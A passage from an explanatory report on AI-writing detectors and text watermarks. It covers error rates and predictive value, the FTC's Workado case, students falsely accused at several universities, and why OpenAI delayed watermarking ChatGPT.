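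Like OpenAI, Turnitin told teachers that a flag did not prove a student had used AI, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*. The warning let Turnitin keep selling the tool while leaving teachers with the final judgment and much of the blame if it was wrong. A year after launch, the software had reviewed more than 200 million papers, according to AAP's *Anniversary and number of papers reviewed sheds new light on data*.

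OpenAI had less reason than a detection company to keep a classifier running. It earned nothing directly from the free tool, and each mistake reflected badly on OpenAI, which had also created the demand for detection. It could drop the classifier, lose little, and work on watermarks, which it can build into its own models. A detection company can't watermark ChatGPT's output and may have little to sell besides classifiers, so it has good reason to pay for the constant retraining that Aaronson described and to present their accuracy in the best light.

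Some of that investment seems to have paid off. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from early 2024, Aaronson put the accuracy of such classifiers well above 90%, but expected it to fall as models improved. Pangram now advertises 99.98% accuracy, according to the Reuters Institute, and independent results are also favourable. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago researchers found that Pangram was the only detector tested that could meet very strict limits on false positives, such as 0.5%, and still detect AI text well. When other software had rewritten AI passages to seem human, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories.

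OpenAI's 2023 decision is therefore poor evidence about classifiers in 2026. OpenAI withdrew one weak, general-purpose model and chose not to keep developing it in public. Companies that depended on detection kept working on classifiers, and at least one got much better results.

### The Workado case

Sellers of detectors also face legal limits on what they can claim. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, acted against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI. Workado sold subscriptions to a detector advertised as more than 98% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) alleges that Workado had no reliable evidence for this claim, and that the detector was about 53% accurate when tested on non-academic AI text.

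The model was a poor match for Workado's customers. Workado claimed that the training data included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, which would have suited the marketers who used the service. According to the FTC complaint, the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, and Workado did not build or train it. The agency noted that wrong results could lead to a false accusation of cheating or the rejection of a journalist's article.

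Chris Mufarrige, who directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the FTC's announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss". This may be slightly unfair, although the exact figure, 53.2%, is far below 98% either way. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, describes the 53.2% as the share of AI-generated texts that the model correctly identified. If so, the comparison with a coin toss would hold only if the model also flagged about half of all human-written texts, and the FTC gave no false-positive rate in its announcement.

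The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) records that Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The commissioners approved the final order by three votes to none, on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers of the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order covers detectors for images and video as well as text, and runs for 20 years with some exceptions. Workado can still sell the detector, but each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

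The FTC objected to Workado's advertising but did not set a minimum accuracy for detectors. OpenAI's classifier caught a smaller share of AI texts in its published test than Workado's did in the FTC's figures, but OpenAI had disclosed its result from the start. The case suggests that companies still advertising accuracy of 98% or more cannot rely on good laboratory results to support the claim if customers submit a different kind of text from the one tested.

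## How accurate must a detector be, and who is harmed when it is wrong?

A detector good enough to prompt a conversation with a student may be far too unreliable to justify failing one. The strength of a flag as evidence depends on the detector's error rates and on how common AI-generated text is in the texts it checks. In independent tests, the best commercial classifiers now flag well under 1% of human writing, a large improvement on 2023. But a large university checks more than 100,000 pieces of work in a term, so even a small error rate produces many false flags, and some students have spent months clearing their names.

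### How often is a flag right?

If a school ran 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, through OpenAI's 2023 classifier, it would flag 52 of the AI-written essays (a 26% detection rate) and 72 of the 800 human-written ones (a 9% false-positive rate). Only 52 of the 124 flags would be correct, so the predictive value of a flag would be 42%. If a teacher accused every flagged student, most of the accusations would be false.

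In general, if p is the share of essays that are AI-written, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate:

predictive value = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The odds that a flag is right are the odds that any given essay is AI-written, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate, d/f. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4, and a flag multiplies them by 26/9, or about 2.9. Only the second factor depends on the detector. A tool that already catches half of all AI text can at most double the odds by catching the rest, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies them by ten.

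OpenAI has published detection rates for its textGrain watermark in the 24 official languages of the EU. It generated 500 prompts in English, translated them into the other 23 languages, and measured how often the detector found the watermark at a false-positive rate of 1%. Detection was highest in Spanish, at 69.0%, and lowest in Romanian, at 42.2%. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in languages where the detection rate was below 60%, so the rate for Romanian should now be higher, but it shows those gains only as bars in a chart.

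| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Predictive value at 2% prevalence | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 26% | 9% | 6% | 42% | 74% |
| textGrain, Romanian, before strengthening | 42.2% | 1% | 46% | 91% | 98% |
| textGrain, Spanish | 69.0% | 1% | 58% | 95% | 99% |

The same detector's flag on a Spanish essay is therefore very strong evidence in one class but only slightly more likely to be right than wrong in another. For a watermark, prevalence means the share of essays that carry one particular company's mark. Essays from other companies' models count as unmarked, so prevalence could be as low as 2% even where many students use AI.

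A detector with a high predictive value can still make many mistakes. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 1,000 of every 100,000 unmarked essays, however good it is at finding marked ones. Davis (2026) made a similar calculation for Washington State University in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*. Turnitin's detector checked 148,547 pieces of work there in autumn 2024, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 1,485 false flags. This assumes that people wrote all of the work, so the real number would be somewhat lower.

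The risk to each student also grows with the number of essays they submit. If 1% of essays are falsely flagged and the errors are independent, a student who submits 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. A classifier's errors probably aren't independent, because if it misclassifies a student's style once, it is likely to do so again. A few students may therefore get several false flags while most get none.

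Nobody knows the true prevalence of AI use in most classrooms, and it depends on what counts as use. Turnitin reported that 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 involved some AI, but only 10% were more than 80% AI-written (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). These estimates come from a detector, so they include its errors. A teacher who checks only suspicious essays starts from a higher prevalence than one who checks everything. But this helps less if the teacher became suspicious because of the same bland, regular style that the detector responds to.

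### What "99.9% effective" could mean

A claim that a detector is "99.9% effective" could refer to at least three different rates. The first is the share of AI-written texts it flags, which doesn't measure errors on human writing, so a tool that flagged every text would score 100%. The second is the share of human texts it correctly leaves alone, on which a tool that never flagged anything would score 100%. The third is the share of all its verdicts that are correct, which depends on the mix of texts, so a tool that flags nothing is right 98% of the time if 2% of essays are AI-written.

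The sellers of two detectors could both advertise a figure of 99.9%, even if one detector's flags are right far more often than the other's. If 2,000 of 100,000 essays are AI-written, a detector that catches 99.9% of AI text but has the 2023 classifier's false-positive rate of 9% produces 1,998 correct flags and 8,820 false ones, so 18% of its flags are right. A detector that correctly passes 99.9% of human text but catches only 26% of AI text produces 520 correct flags and 98 false ones, so 84% of its flags are right.

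A low miss rate does not show that a detector is accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* tested an open-source detector that, at a middling threshold, missed fewer than 2% of AI-generated passages but wrongly flagged 95% of human-written ones as AI-generated.

### What independent tests found

Much of the distrust of classifiers goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues at Stanford. According to Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), the seven popular detectors they tested misclassified more than 61% of essays by non-native English writers but were nearly perfect on essays by native writers. The usual explanation is that people writing in a second language tend to use shorter sentences, a smaller vocabulary and fewer idioms, and the detectors treated this predictability as a sign of AI. The result was a good reason not to trust the detectors of 2023, but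 it is weak evidence about the accuracy of products that companies have since rebuilt.

Commercial detectors did much better in the test by the Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, product and restaurant reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. Four language models then wrote a counterpart to each passage, similar in content and length. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later tested the detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three newer models wrote the AI passages.

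| Detector | Human text flagged, Jabarian and Imas | AI text missed, Jabarian and Imas | Human text flagged, Epoch AI | AI text missed, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 3.8% | 0.3% |

The Jabarian and Imas figures use a threshold of 0.5, and the ranges cover the four models. Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict, and the last column covers passages written from a simple prompt. On a harder set of AI passages, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% overall and roughly a quarter or more of the scientific writing.

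A detector that makes no errors on n test texts could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 3/n. For Pangram, that limit is 0.15% in the first test and 0.6% in the second, and a rate of 0.6% would mean 600 false flags in 100,000 essays. Epoch AI's limit should be a little higher, because it took five passages from each author and so had fewer independent cases than passages.

In the first test, Originality.ai rarely flagged human writing but missed much of the AI text. In the second, it missed less AI text but flagged human writing more often, and 16 of its 19 false flags were on fiction. The company may have changed the detector or its threshold between the tests, or the choice of texts may explain the difference. A buyer who relied on the first test would not have expected so many false flags.

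Text length also affects accuracy. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each type of text, GPTZero still flagged 2.4% of human-written Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, but none of the résumés, which averaged about 790. These error rates are probably slightly too low, because they chose the thresholds using the same texts on which they tested the detectors.

Neither test used student essays or included Turnitin, the detector at the centre of most of the university disputes described below. The closest evidence on student writing comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. False positives were very rare when only "AI" verdicts counted. Counting "mixed" verdicts as well made them much more common for Pangram but only slightly more common for GPTZero.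 GPTZero's rate rose roughly tenfold when the study counted both "mixed" verdicts and less confident ones. The rates were higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant submitted several essays.

### Are detectors still biased against some writers?

The evidence since 2023 suggests that bias against non-native writers depends on the detector. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out that Liang and colleagues used a small dataset, and cites later work in which carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against these writers. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) notes that Turnitin reported a significant difference only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, although this is a company's finding about its own product.

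The largest recent study gives more reason for concern. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native English writers, testing both the author's original and a version corrected by a native-speaking professional editor. On the originals written before ChatGPT, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Four detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1%, and six flagged more than 88%.

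Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of style, because the author and the content stay the same. One detector, MAGE, wrongly flagged 16.7% of the originals but only 7.6% of the edited versions, while Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. A student who pays an editor to polish their English and avoid suspicion might therefore increase it, depending on the detector. Heavier editing generally changed the scores more.

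The study has important limits. Park and colleagues tested research tools at their default settings, not the commercial products that universities buy. They had no comparison group of native writers, so they could not directly measure bias between the groups. A detector may also have a low false-positive rate only because it rarely flags anything, and tests on human writing alone cannot show whether it does. One author works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

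Autistic writers have long complained that detectors mistake their style for AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut the posts to 300 words each, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the researchers had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. The detector was also built for GPT-2, and few institutions would use it today.

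Park and colleagues tested what may be the same detector, or a closely related one, and it flagged 93% of the academic manuscripts in their study. Either the type of text greatly affects the results, or the two teams set up the tool differently. In both cases, an error rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the error rate in another.

### Students accused on weak evidence

In November 2024 a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York submitted an essay, and Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%. The student, who is autistic and had worked with a tutor from a university support programme, denied using AI. The professor gave the essay a zero. The university recorded a violation and ordered the student to attend a plagiarism workshop, although the student's parents had run the essay through two other detectors that reported a 0% chance of AI writing.

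The student sued, and in January 2026 the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from the student's record. After the finding, the professor had sent an email that weakened the accusation. The university had also ignored the other detectors' results, and the official who issued the decision had handled the appeal as well. Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate. But scores of 100% and 0% for the same essay cannot both be right, and the scores alone give no way to choose between them.

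The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, published several cases in July 2025 under the title *AI and academic misconduct*. In one, a university gave an autistic student a mark of zero after detection software flagged an essay. The same software had flagged an earlier essay by the student, and the university had accepted then that the student had not used AI. The OIA upheld the student's complaint because the university had not properly considered the student's plans and notes or shared all its evidence. When the university looked at the case again, it found no misconduct. Human review had not prevented the original mistake, even though the panel had compared the essay with the student's other work as well as considering the software's result.

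The other two cases show that the universities had not proved their accusations fairly, but they do not show that the detector was wrong. The OIA upheld a complaint from an international student whose work Turnitin had flagged, because the university had shown the student none of its evidence before an oral examination. It partly upheld another complaint, in which a panel had treated looking up synonyms on Google as an admission of using AI to paraphrase, and the university had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native writers. In that second case, the OIA accepted a separate finding that another person had given the student too much help.

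The OIA said such complaints were few, and it did not uphold all of them. In one case, the student had admitted during an oral examination to using AI without declaring it. Students who accept a penalty because they can't face an appeal don't appear in the complaints, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how common false accusations are. A 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley found that 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Some of these teenagers may have used AI as alleged, and the survey does not show how many of the accusations came from a detector.

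The largest known set of accusations comes from Australian Catholic University. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents that put misconduct referrals in 2024 at nearly 6,000, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It also said it immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector, but emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

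One of the accused, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is part of the reason she didn't get a graduate position. A paramedic student whose essay had scored 84% on the detector handed over dozens of pages of evidence. When he asked for the university's evidence, it sent him a copy of his essay without the detector's highlighting.

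### Universities that switched detectors off

Australian Catholic University (2025) turned off Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025, at first as a pilot. The University of Waterloo in Canada did the same in September. Its staff had tested the detector and more than once seen it label human writing as 100% AI-generated, according to the university's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025). ITWeb reported that the University of Cape Town disabled its detector in October 2025, and that Stellenbosch University and the University of the Free State have also moved away from such tools. Curtin University in Australia announced in *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) that it would switch the feature off from January 2026. Washington State cancelled its contract the next month, and in August a working group at Mount Royal University (2026) in Canada advised against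 using detectors in misconduct cases.

The universities also gave reasons other than accuracy. Waterloo mentioned the cost in US dollars, and Curtin mentioned trust and redesigning assessments. At Washington State, Davis noted that only instructors could see the results, so students could not raise a problem before they were accused. A third of the AI cases that went to the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. Whether or not those students had used AI, the university had put them through a formal process that it could not support.

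Waterloo went further and claimed that no product on the market could identify AI text effectively. Results that Jabarian and Imas published the same month make this hard to defend as a statement about all detectors. Waterloo based its view partly on studies from 2023 and 2024. Its decision about Turnitin is easier to justify, because Waterloo had seen the product fail on Waterloo's own texts and there was no comparable independent test in Turnitin's favour.

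### When a flag is right but people read too much into it

A false flag is a mistake by the detector. If a detector correctly finds that an AI system processed a text and a teacher wrongly concludes that the student cheated, the mistake is the teacher's. Improving detectors reduces only the first kind of mistake.

A watermark makes the second kind especially likely, because a text carries one even if the model only translated a student's own work. The predictive values given earlier therefore refer only to the presence of the watermark. Suppose 200 of 1,000 Spanish essays are watermarked, and the detector correctly flags 138 of them and wrongly flags 8 others. If half of the watermarked essays are students' own work that ChatGPT translated with the school's permission, and the detector catches both halves equally well, then 95% of the 146 flagged essays carry a watermark but only 69 of them,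 or 47%, involve cheating.

This could bring back an unfairness that watermarks seem to remove. A watermark detector does not respond to a writer's natural style, so it has no obvious reason to misjudge people who write simply in a second language. But those people also have more reason to ask a model to translate or rephrase their work. Aformeziem cites research in which international students in the UK used AI mainly to overcome language barriers and meet unfamiliar academic standards. If schools treat every watermark as proof of cheating, these students could again face more than their share of accusations, this time because of correct flags. (Light proofreading is less of a risk, since it leaves little watermark.)

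The same question arises with classifiers when they return a "mixed" verdict or when a school permits grammar software. Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict limit on false positives in education, partly because a detector held to that limit would be unlikely to flag text that AI had only corrected. This is plausible, but their test can't confirm it because it included only passages written entirely by humans or entirely by AI.

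People can read too much into signs of AI use even without a detector. In a case reported in Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026), a marketing student at the University of Groningen asked ChatGPT to reorganise the reference list of a thesis, and the chatbot introduced errors. The student admitted this at once and produced an earlier list without the errors. The examiners still found fraud, reasoning that three sources cited in the text but missing from the list must also be AI inventions. The judge at the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for education cases, searched for the three sources and found them all. The court cleared the student of fraud, though two other students with AI cases before it that summer were less successful.

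### What happens without a detector?

Switching a detector off removes its false flags but lets more AI-written work go unnoticed. This harms students who did the work themselves and then compete with those who didn't for grades, places and jobs. It also makes a degree weaker evidence of what its holder can do. In the memo that cancelled the detector, Davis acknowledged that AI can now earn passing grades on many types of university assessment.

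This harm could be large. Suppose that one in ten of the 148,547 pieces of work at Washington State had been mainly AI-written, the share that Turnitin estimated for Australia. A detector that caught only half of them, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would have flagged about 7,400 pieces correctly and 1,300 wrongly. Without it, instructors would have had to find those 7,400 some other way or let them pass. Catching them would not help the students whose work was wrongly flagged, and the university's own figures suggest that instructors brought some accusations with no evidence besides the detector's flag.

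Missed detections can also be unfair. At the detection rates OpenAI published before strengthening its watermark, a student who submitted Spanish text from ChatGPT was about 1.6 times as likely to be caught as one who submitted Romanian text. Watermark checks can't catch students who use a model without a watermark, or one whose detector their school can't access.

Teachers who don't use a detector usually rely on their own judgement, which can also be wrong. Davis cites research in which even people with a lot of experience of AI mistook at least 4% of human texts for AI-generated ones, a higher rate than Turnitin claims for its software. Teachers who rarely use AI do worse. Teachers also have no published error rates, and they may share a classifier's bias against formulaic or non-native writing without anyone measuring it.

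However, a person can look for evidence that others can check. Ali's *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* reports that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-generated thesis, citing the thesis's fabricated references. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but not whether a sentence "sounds like AI". The Groningen case shows that such evidence can still mislead if nobody checks it.

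Oral examinations, supervised writing and a record of drafts can help show who did the work, but they take staff time. When Washington State University cancelled its detector mid-semester, a complaint published in the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) pointed out that not every course could replace written assignments with in-person assessment.

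Flagging an essay only when a detector and a human reviewer both suspect it could greatly reduce false flags. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, the reviewer wrongly suspects 4%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would wrongly flag only 0.04%, or 40 essays in 100,000 instead of the detector's 1,000. The benefit is probably much smaller with a classifier, because the same style may mislead both. A watermark's false flags come mainly from chance, so a reviewer's opinion adds more independent evidence. In either case, the reviewer would have to judge the essay before seeing the detector's result, since a teacher who has just seen "100% AI" is unlikely to read it with an open mind.

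### How the threshold depends on what follows

Acting on a detector's flag does more good than harm on average only if the odds that the flag is correct are greater than the ratio of the harm of acting on a false flag to the benefit of acting on a correct one. If the harm and benefit are equal, the flag's predictive value (the probability that it is correct) must exceed 50%. If punishing an innocent student is 99 times as bad as catching a guilty one is good, the predictive value must exceed 99%.

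At a prevalence of 2%, a watermark detected in Spanish text has a predictive value of 58%. By this standard, that might justify asking a student how they wrote an essay but not giving it a zero. With a detection rate of 69%, reaching a predictive value of 99% would require a false-positive rate of about one in 7,000, or about one in 570 if the prevalence were 20%. The actual requirement would be stricter, because a threshold that produces fewer false flags also catches less marked text. OpenAI has published textGrain's detection rates only for a false-positive rate of 1%, so the published figures don't show how much stricter.

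It is also hard to show that a classifier meets such a strict limit. To support a claim of one false positive in 7,000, a test would have to include about 21,000 human texts without a single error. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram missed only about 1% of most models' text even when they limited false positives to one in 10,000, but their 1,992 human passages were too few to measure a rate that low. Watermarks have an advantage because a developer can calculate their false positive rate in advance. However, that rate covers only mistakes about whether the text has the watermark, not about whether the student broke a rule.

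When no individual suffers from a false flag, a much weaker detector can be useful. Someone who wants to know how much of a website's content is AI-generated doesn't need to know which articles those are. If a detector flags a share q of all texts, d of AI-generated texts and f of human-written texts, the true AI-generated share is (q − f)/(d − f). For example, if the Spanish detector flags 2.36% of a collection, the estimate is 1.36/68, or 2%, although 42% of the individual flags are wrong. This works only if the detector's error rates hold for that collection, which is a large assumption for a classifier.

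Many universities try to limit the harm by saying that a flag only starts an investigation. That would justify a lower threshold if investigations were quick and private. At ACU, the nursing student lost six months and possibly a job before the university cleared her, so an investigation there could do nearly as much damage as a penalty.

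## Why did OpenAI leave a text watermark unreleased for years?

OpenAI had a working prototype of a text watermark by November 2022, but it did not announce one for ChatGPT until October 2026, when it cited EU law. The best-supported explanation is that its leaders feared losing customers to rivals that didn't watermark. In public, OpenAI said that people could defeat the watermark too easily, that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers, and that signed metadata might work better. These concerns had some substance, but they are mostly reasons not to give everyone a detector, and OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text while restricting access to the detector.

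### The internal debate

OpenAI hired a researcher to work on text watermarking in 2022, according to the company's account in Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024). In November 2022, Aaronson told an audience at the University of Texas that OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype. OpenAI hoped to include it in future products, ForkLog reported in *OpenAI to label text generated by AI algorithms*.

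Much of what is publicly known about the next 20 months comes from an August 2024 Wall Street Journal article. The Journal based some of its claims on internal documents it had seen and others on what unnamed people familiar with the project told it.

The claim that the watermark was 99.9% effective comes from the documents, as do the results of two surveys from April 2023. In one, which OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users, 69% expected detection technology to lead to false accusations, and almost 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a competitor did not. *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the passage in full. Futurism and BGR (*OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT*, 2024) both wrote that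 these users would stop using ChatGPT, which is a much stronger claim.

The article's best-known line, that releasing the tool was "just a matter of pressing a button", came from one anonymous person. According to OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, the Journal based its claim that the tool had been ready for about a year on the documents and its unnamed sources.

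The Journal also reported that OpenAI staff had last discussed the watermark in early June 2024 and decided to look at less controversial alternatives. They wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation. Without one, they thought, OpenAI would risk its "credibility as responsible actors", as The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) recounts. So at least some people at OpenAI thought that waiting was risky too.

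An OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal that the method was technically promising but had "important risks we're weighing while we research alternatives". OpenAI described those risks on 4 August, in an update to a May blog post.

### What the figures meant

The 99.9% figure in the documents applied only when ChatGPT had produced "enough" new text. Justin Fisher, commenting on Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), objected that "enough" might mean many books' worth, and that the figure did not show how well detection worked on a student paper or on edited text. His worry about length was probably excessive. Aaronson had said in 2022 that the prototype needed only a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal, so an unedited 1,000-word essay should have been long enough. OpenAI's update confirmed that Fisher was right about editing.

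The two surveys don't contradict each other, because most people would benefit from checking what others send them, while ChatGPT's users would have their own text checked. The worldwide survey was probably the poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI described to the Partnership on AI. That poll covered disclosure and detection in several media.

The user survey is weak evidence of how many customers OpenAI would have lost. People don't always do what they say they will in a survey, and using ChatGPT less could mean anything from asking one fewer question a week to almost never using it. The question was also about a case where a rival did not watermark, so the answers don't show what would happen if all the large companies did.

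Some of those users may have feared false accusations because of classifiers such as OpenAI's own, which was still public in April 2023. A watermark detector can have a far lower false-positive rate than those classifiers, and explaining this well might have reassured some of them, but customers can leave even when their fears are unfounded.

### Was it too easy to defeat?

In its August update, OpenAI said the watermark was highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing. But it said more extensive rewriting made the watermark "trivial" for bad actors to evade.

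This is a serious objection if the aim is to catch organised deception. A propaganda operation would bother to remove the watermark and people using ChatGPT for harmless purposes would not, so the detector would mostly find harmless text. People would then be reassured by its negative results just when they ought to be suspicious. OpenAI had already withdrawn a weak detector, its text classifier. It told the Partnership on AI that it did so partly because of concerns that people were relying on the tool for consequential decisions despite the warnings.

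The objection is less convincing for schools. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson said that most academic cheaters make little effort, because otherwise they would do the work. A teacher with 15 years' experience made a similar point on Daily Nous, comparing a watermark to a speed limit, which slows most drivers but can't stop a determined one. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that most AI-generated content remains identifiable, but accepts that watermarks will be of limited use when the stakes are high. None of these judgements comes with data on how many students would evade a watermark.

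OpenAI held its image tools to a different standard. In early 2024 it began adding Content Credentials, a form of metadata, to DALL·E 3 images, even though it told the Partnership on AI that even unsophisticated people could easily evade metadata. Its DALL·E 3 classifier was more durable, with over 95% accuracy after common edits in early internal tests, but OpenAI offered it only to selected testers. OpenAI could have treated text in much the same way, by adding a fragile watermark to all of it and restricting access to the detector.

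OpenAI was eventually willing to release a text watermark even though editing could still badly weaken it. Rijo reported that in OpenAI's 2026 tests, textGrain caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a false-positive target of 1%, but detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. TextGrain is a newer method than the 2024 version, so these figures don't show how well the earlier one would have done.

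A fragile watermark is still somewhat useful because it identifies text that people leave unaltered. Adding it also seems to have had little downside, since OpenAI had found that it did not make ChatGPT's text worse, according to BGR. False reassurance comes from a detector's results, so wording them more clearly or restricting access to the detector could reduce it.

OpenAI also worried that attackers could use a public detector. Aaronson told Axios that this had made the company wary from the beginning. Staff discussed giving the detector only to teachers or to companies that help schools find AI-written work, which would have avoided part of the problem.

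### Would it stigmatise non-native speakers?

OpenAI wrote in August 2024, without giving figures, that its research suggested the watermark could affect some groups disproportionately. For example, OpenAI said, the watermark might stigmatise non-native English speakers' use of AI as a writing aid.

The example is about correct flags, such as one on an essay that a student wrote and then translated with ChatGPT. A more accurate detector would not protect that student from a teacher who assumes the student cheated. OpenAI had particular reason to take this risk seriously because it had found indications that its withdrawn classifier was unfair to some of the same students.

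The argument also applies to people at work. One commenter on Daily Nous imagined a government report that was at least as good as any other, but that officials would reject if they knew AI had helped to write it. Others replied that if readers would reject a text on learning how someone wrote it, that is a reason to tell them. The commenters disagree about whether dislike of AI text is a prejudice or a preference that readers are entitled to act on. It looks like a prejudice if a teacher marks a student down for using translation software that the school permits, but more legitimate if a customer pays extra for a story because the seller claims to have written it unaided.

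A hidden watermark stigmatises nobody until someone checks for it. The concern about stigma is therefore mainly an objection to opening a detector to the public, and to schools that treat every flag as cheating. It also applies, to some extent, to watermarking itself, because a company could open its detector years later and expose text that people had thought nobody could check.

Non-native speakers still came under suspicion while OpenAI withheld the watermark. Schools were already using classifiers, some of which flagged these students' writing even when they had used no AI. A watermark would not have replaced the classifiers, because it could have identified only ChatGPT's text, but it might have given schools better evidence in some cases.

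### Was signed metadata a better option?

OpenAI's third reason was that signed metadata has no false positives. The company correctly pointed out that even a watermark detector with a low false-positive rate would make many mistakes across a large volume of text.

But OpenAI had accepted false positives elsewhere. Three months earlier, it had invited researchers to apply for access to its DALL·E 3 classifier, which wrongly flagged up to 0.5% of images not made by AI. Restricting access limited the number of checks, and OpenAI could have done the same with a text detector. The number of false positives depends on how many unmarked texts people check, so the risk of them is not a reason to leave AI-generated text unmarked.

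The objection OpenAI had just raised to watermarks also applies much more strongly to metadata, which is lost as soon as a student copies an answer into an essay. Checking metadata would lead to almost no false accusations, but it would miss most of the essays that teachers worry about.

OpenAI said that its research on text metadata was at an early stage and that it could not yet judge how well the method would work. In its May 2026 announcement on content provenance, it called metadata "not foolproof" and said it was adding SynthID watermarks to its images as well. That autumn, it began marking ChatGPT's text with a watermark.

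### Why Google went ahead

Google announced on 14 May 2024 that it was watermarking text in the Gemini app and website, about three weeks before OpenAI staff met and decided to look for alternatives. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) cited the risk of misinformation and phishing as the reason. Google admitted that thorough rewriting could greatly reduce the detector's confidence and said that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet", but argued that the watermark could still make AI text harder to misuse.

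Google and OpenAI therefore largely agreed about what a text watermark could do. They disagreed about whether a partial solution was worth deploying.

In October 2024 Google published its method in *Nature* and released the code so that other developers could watermark their own models' text. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) that a sophisticated method is no use if it can't work at the scale on which people use AI. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a *Nature* editorial pointed out that a determined person could still remove such a watermark fairly easily. Releasing the code probably also suited Google commercially, because the more rivals adopted watermarks, the less reason anyone would have to leave Gemini over them.

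Google also took less commercial risk. It had large businesses besides Gemini, while ChatGPT was OpenAI's best-known product and the one that schools most associated with cheating. Google also gave few people access to its text detector, so a student using Gemini had little reason to fear that a teacher would check, which presumably made the watermark easier for users to accept. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson praises Google's decision to mark text but says the restricted access made the watermark of limited use to academic colleagues who wanted to know whether their students were using AI.

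In Google's experiment on 20 million responses, people rated watermarked answers about as highly as unwatermarked ones. This can't settle whether OpenAI was right to worry about its customers, because OpenAI's survey was about how people would react to knowing that ChatGPT marked their text.

### How much did the fear of losing customers matter?

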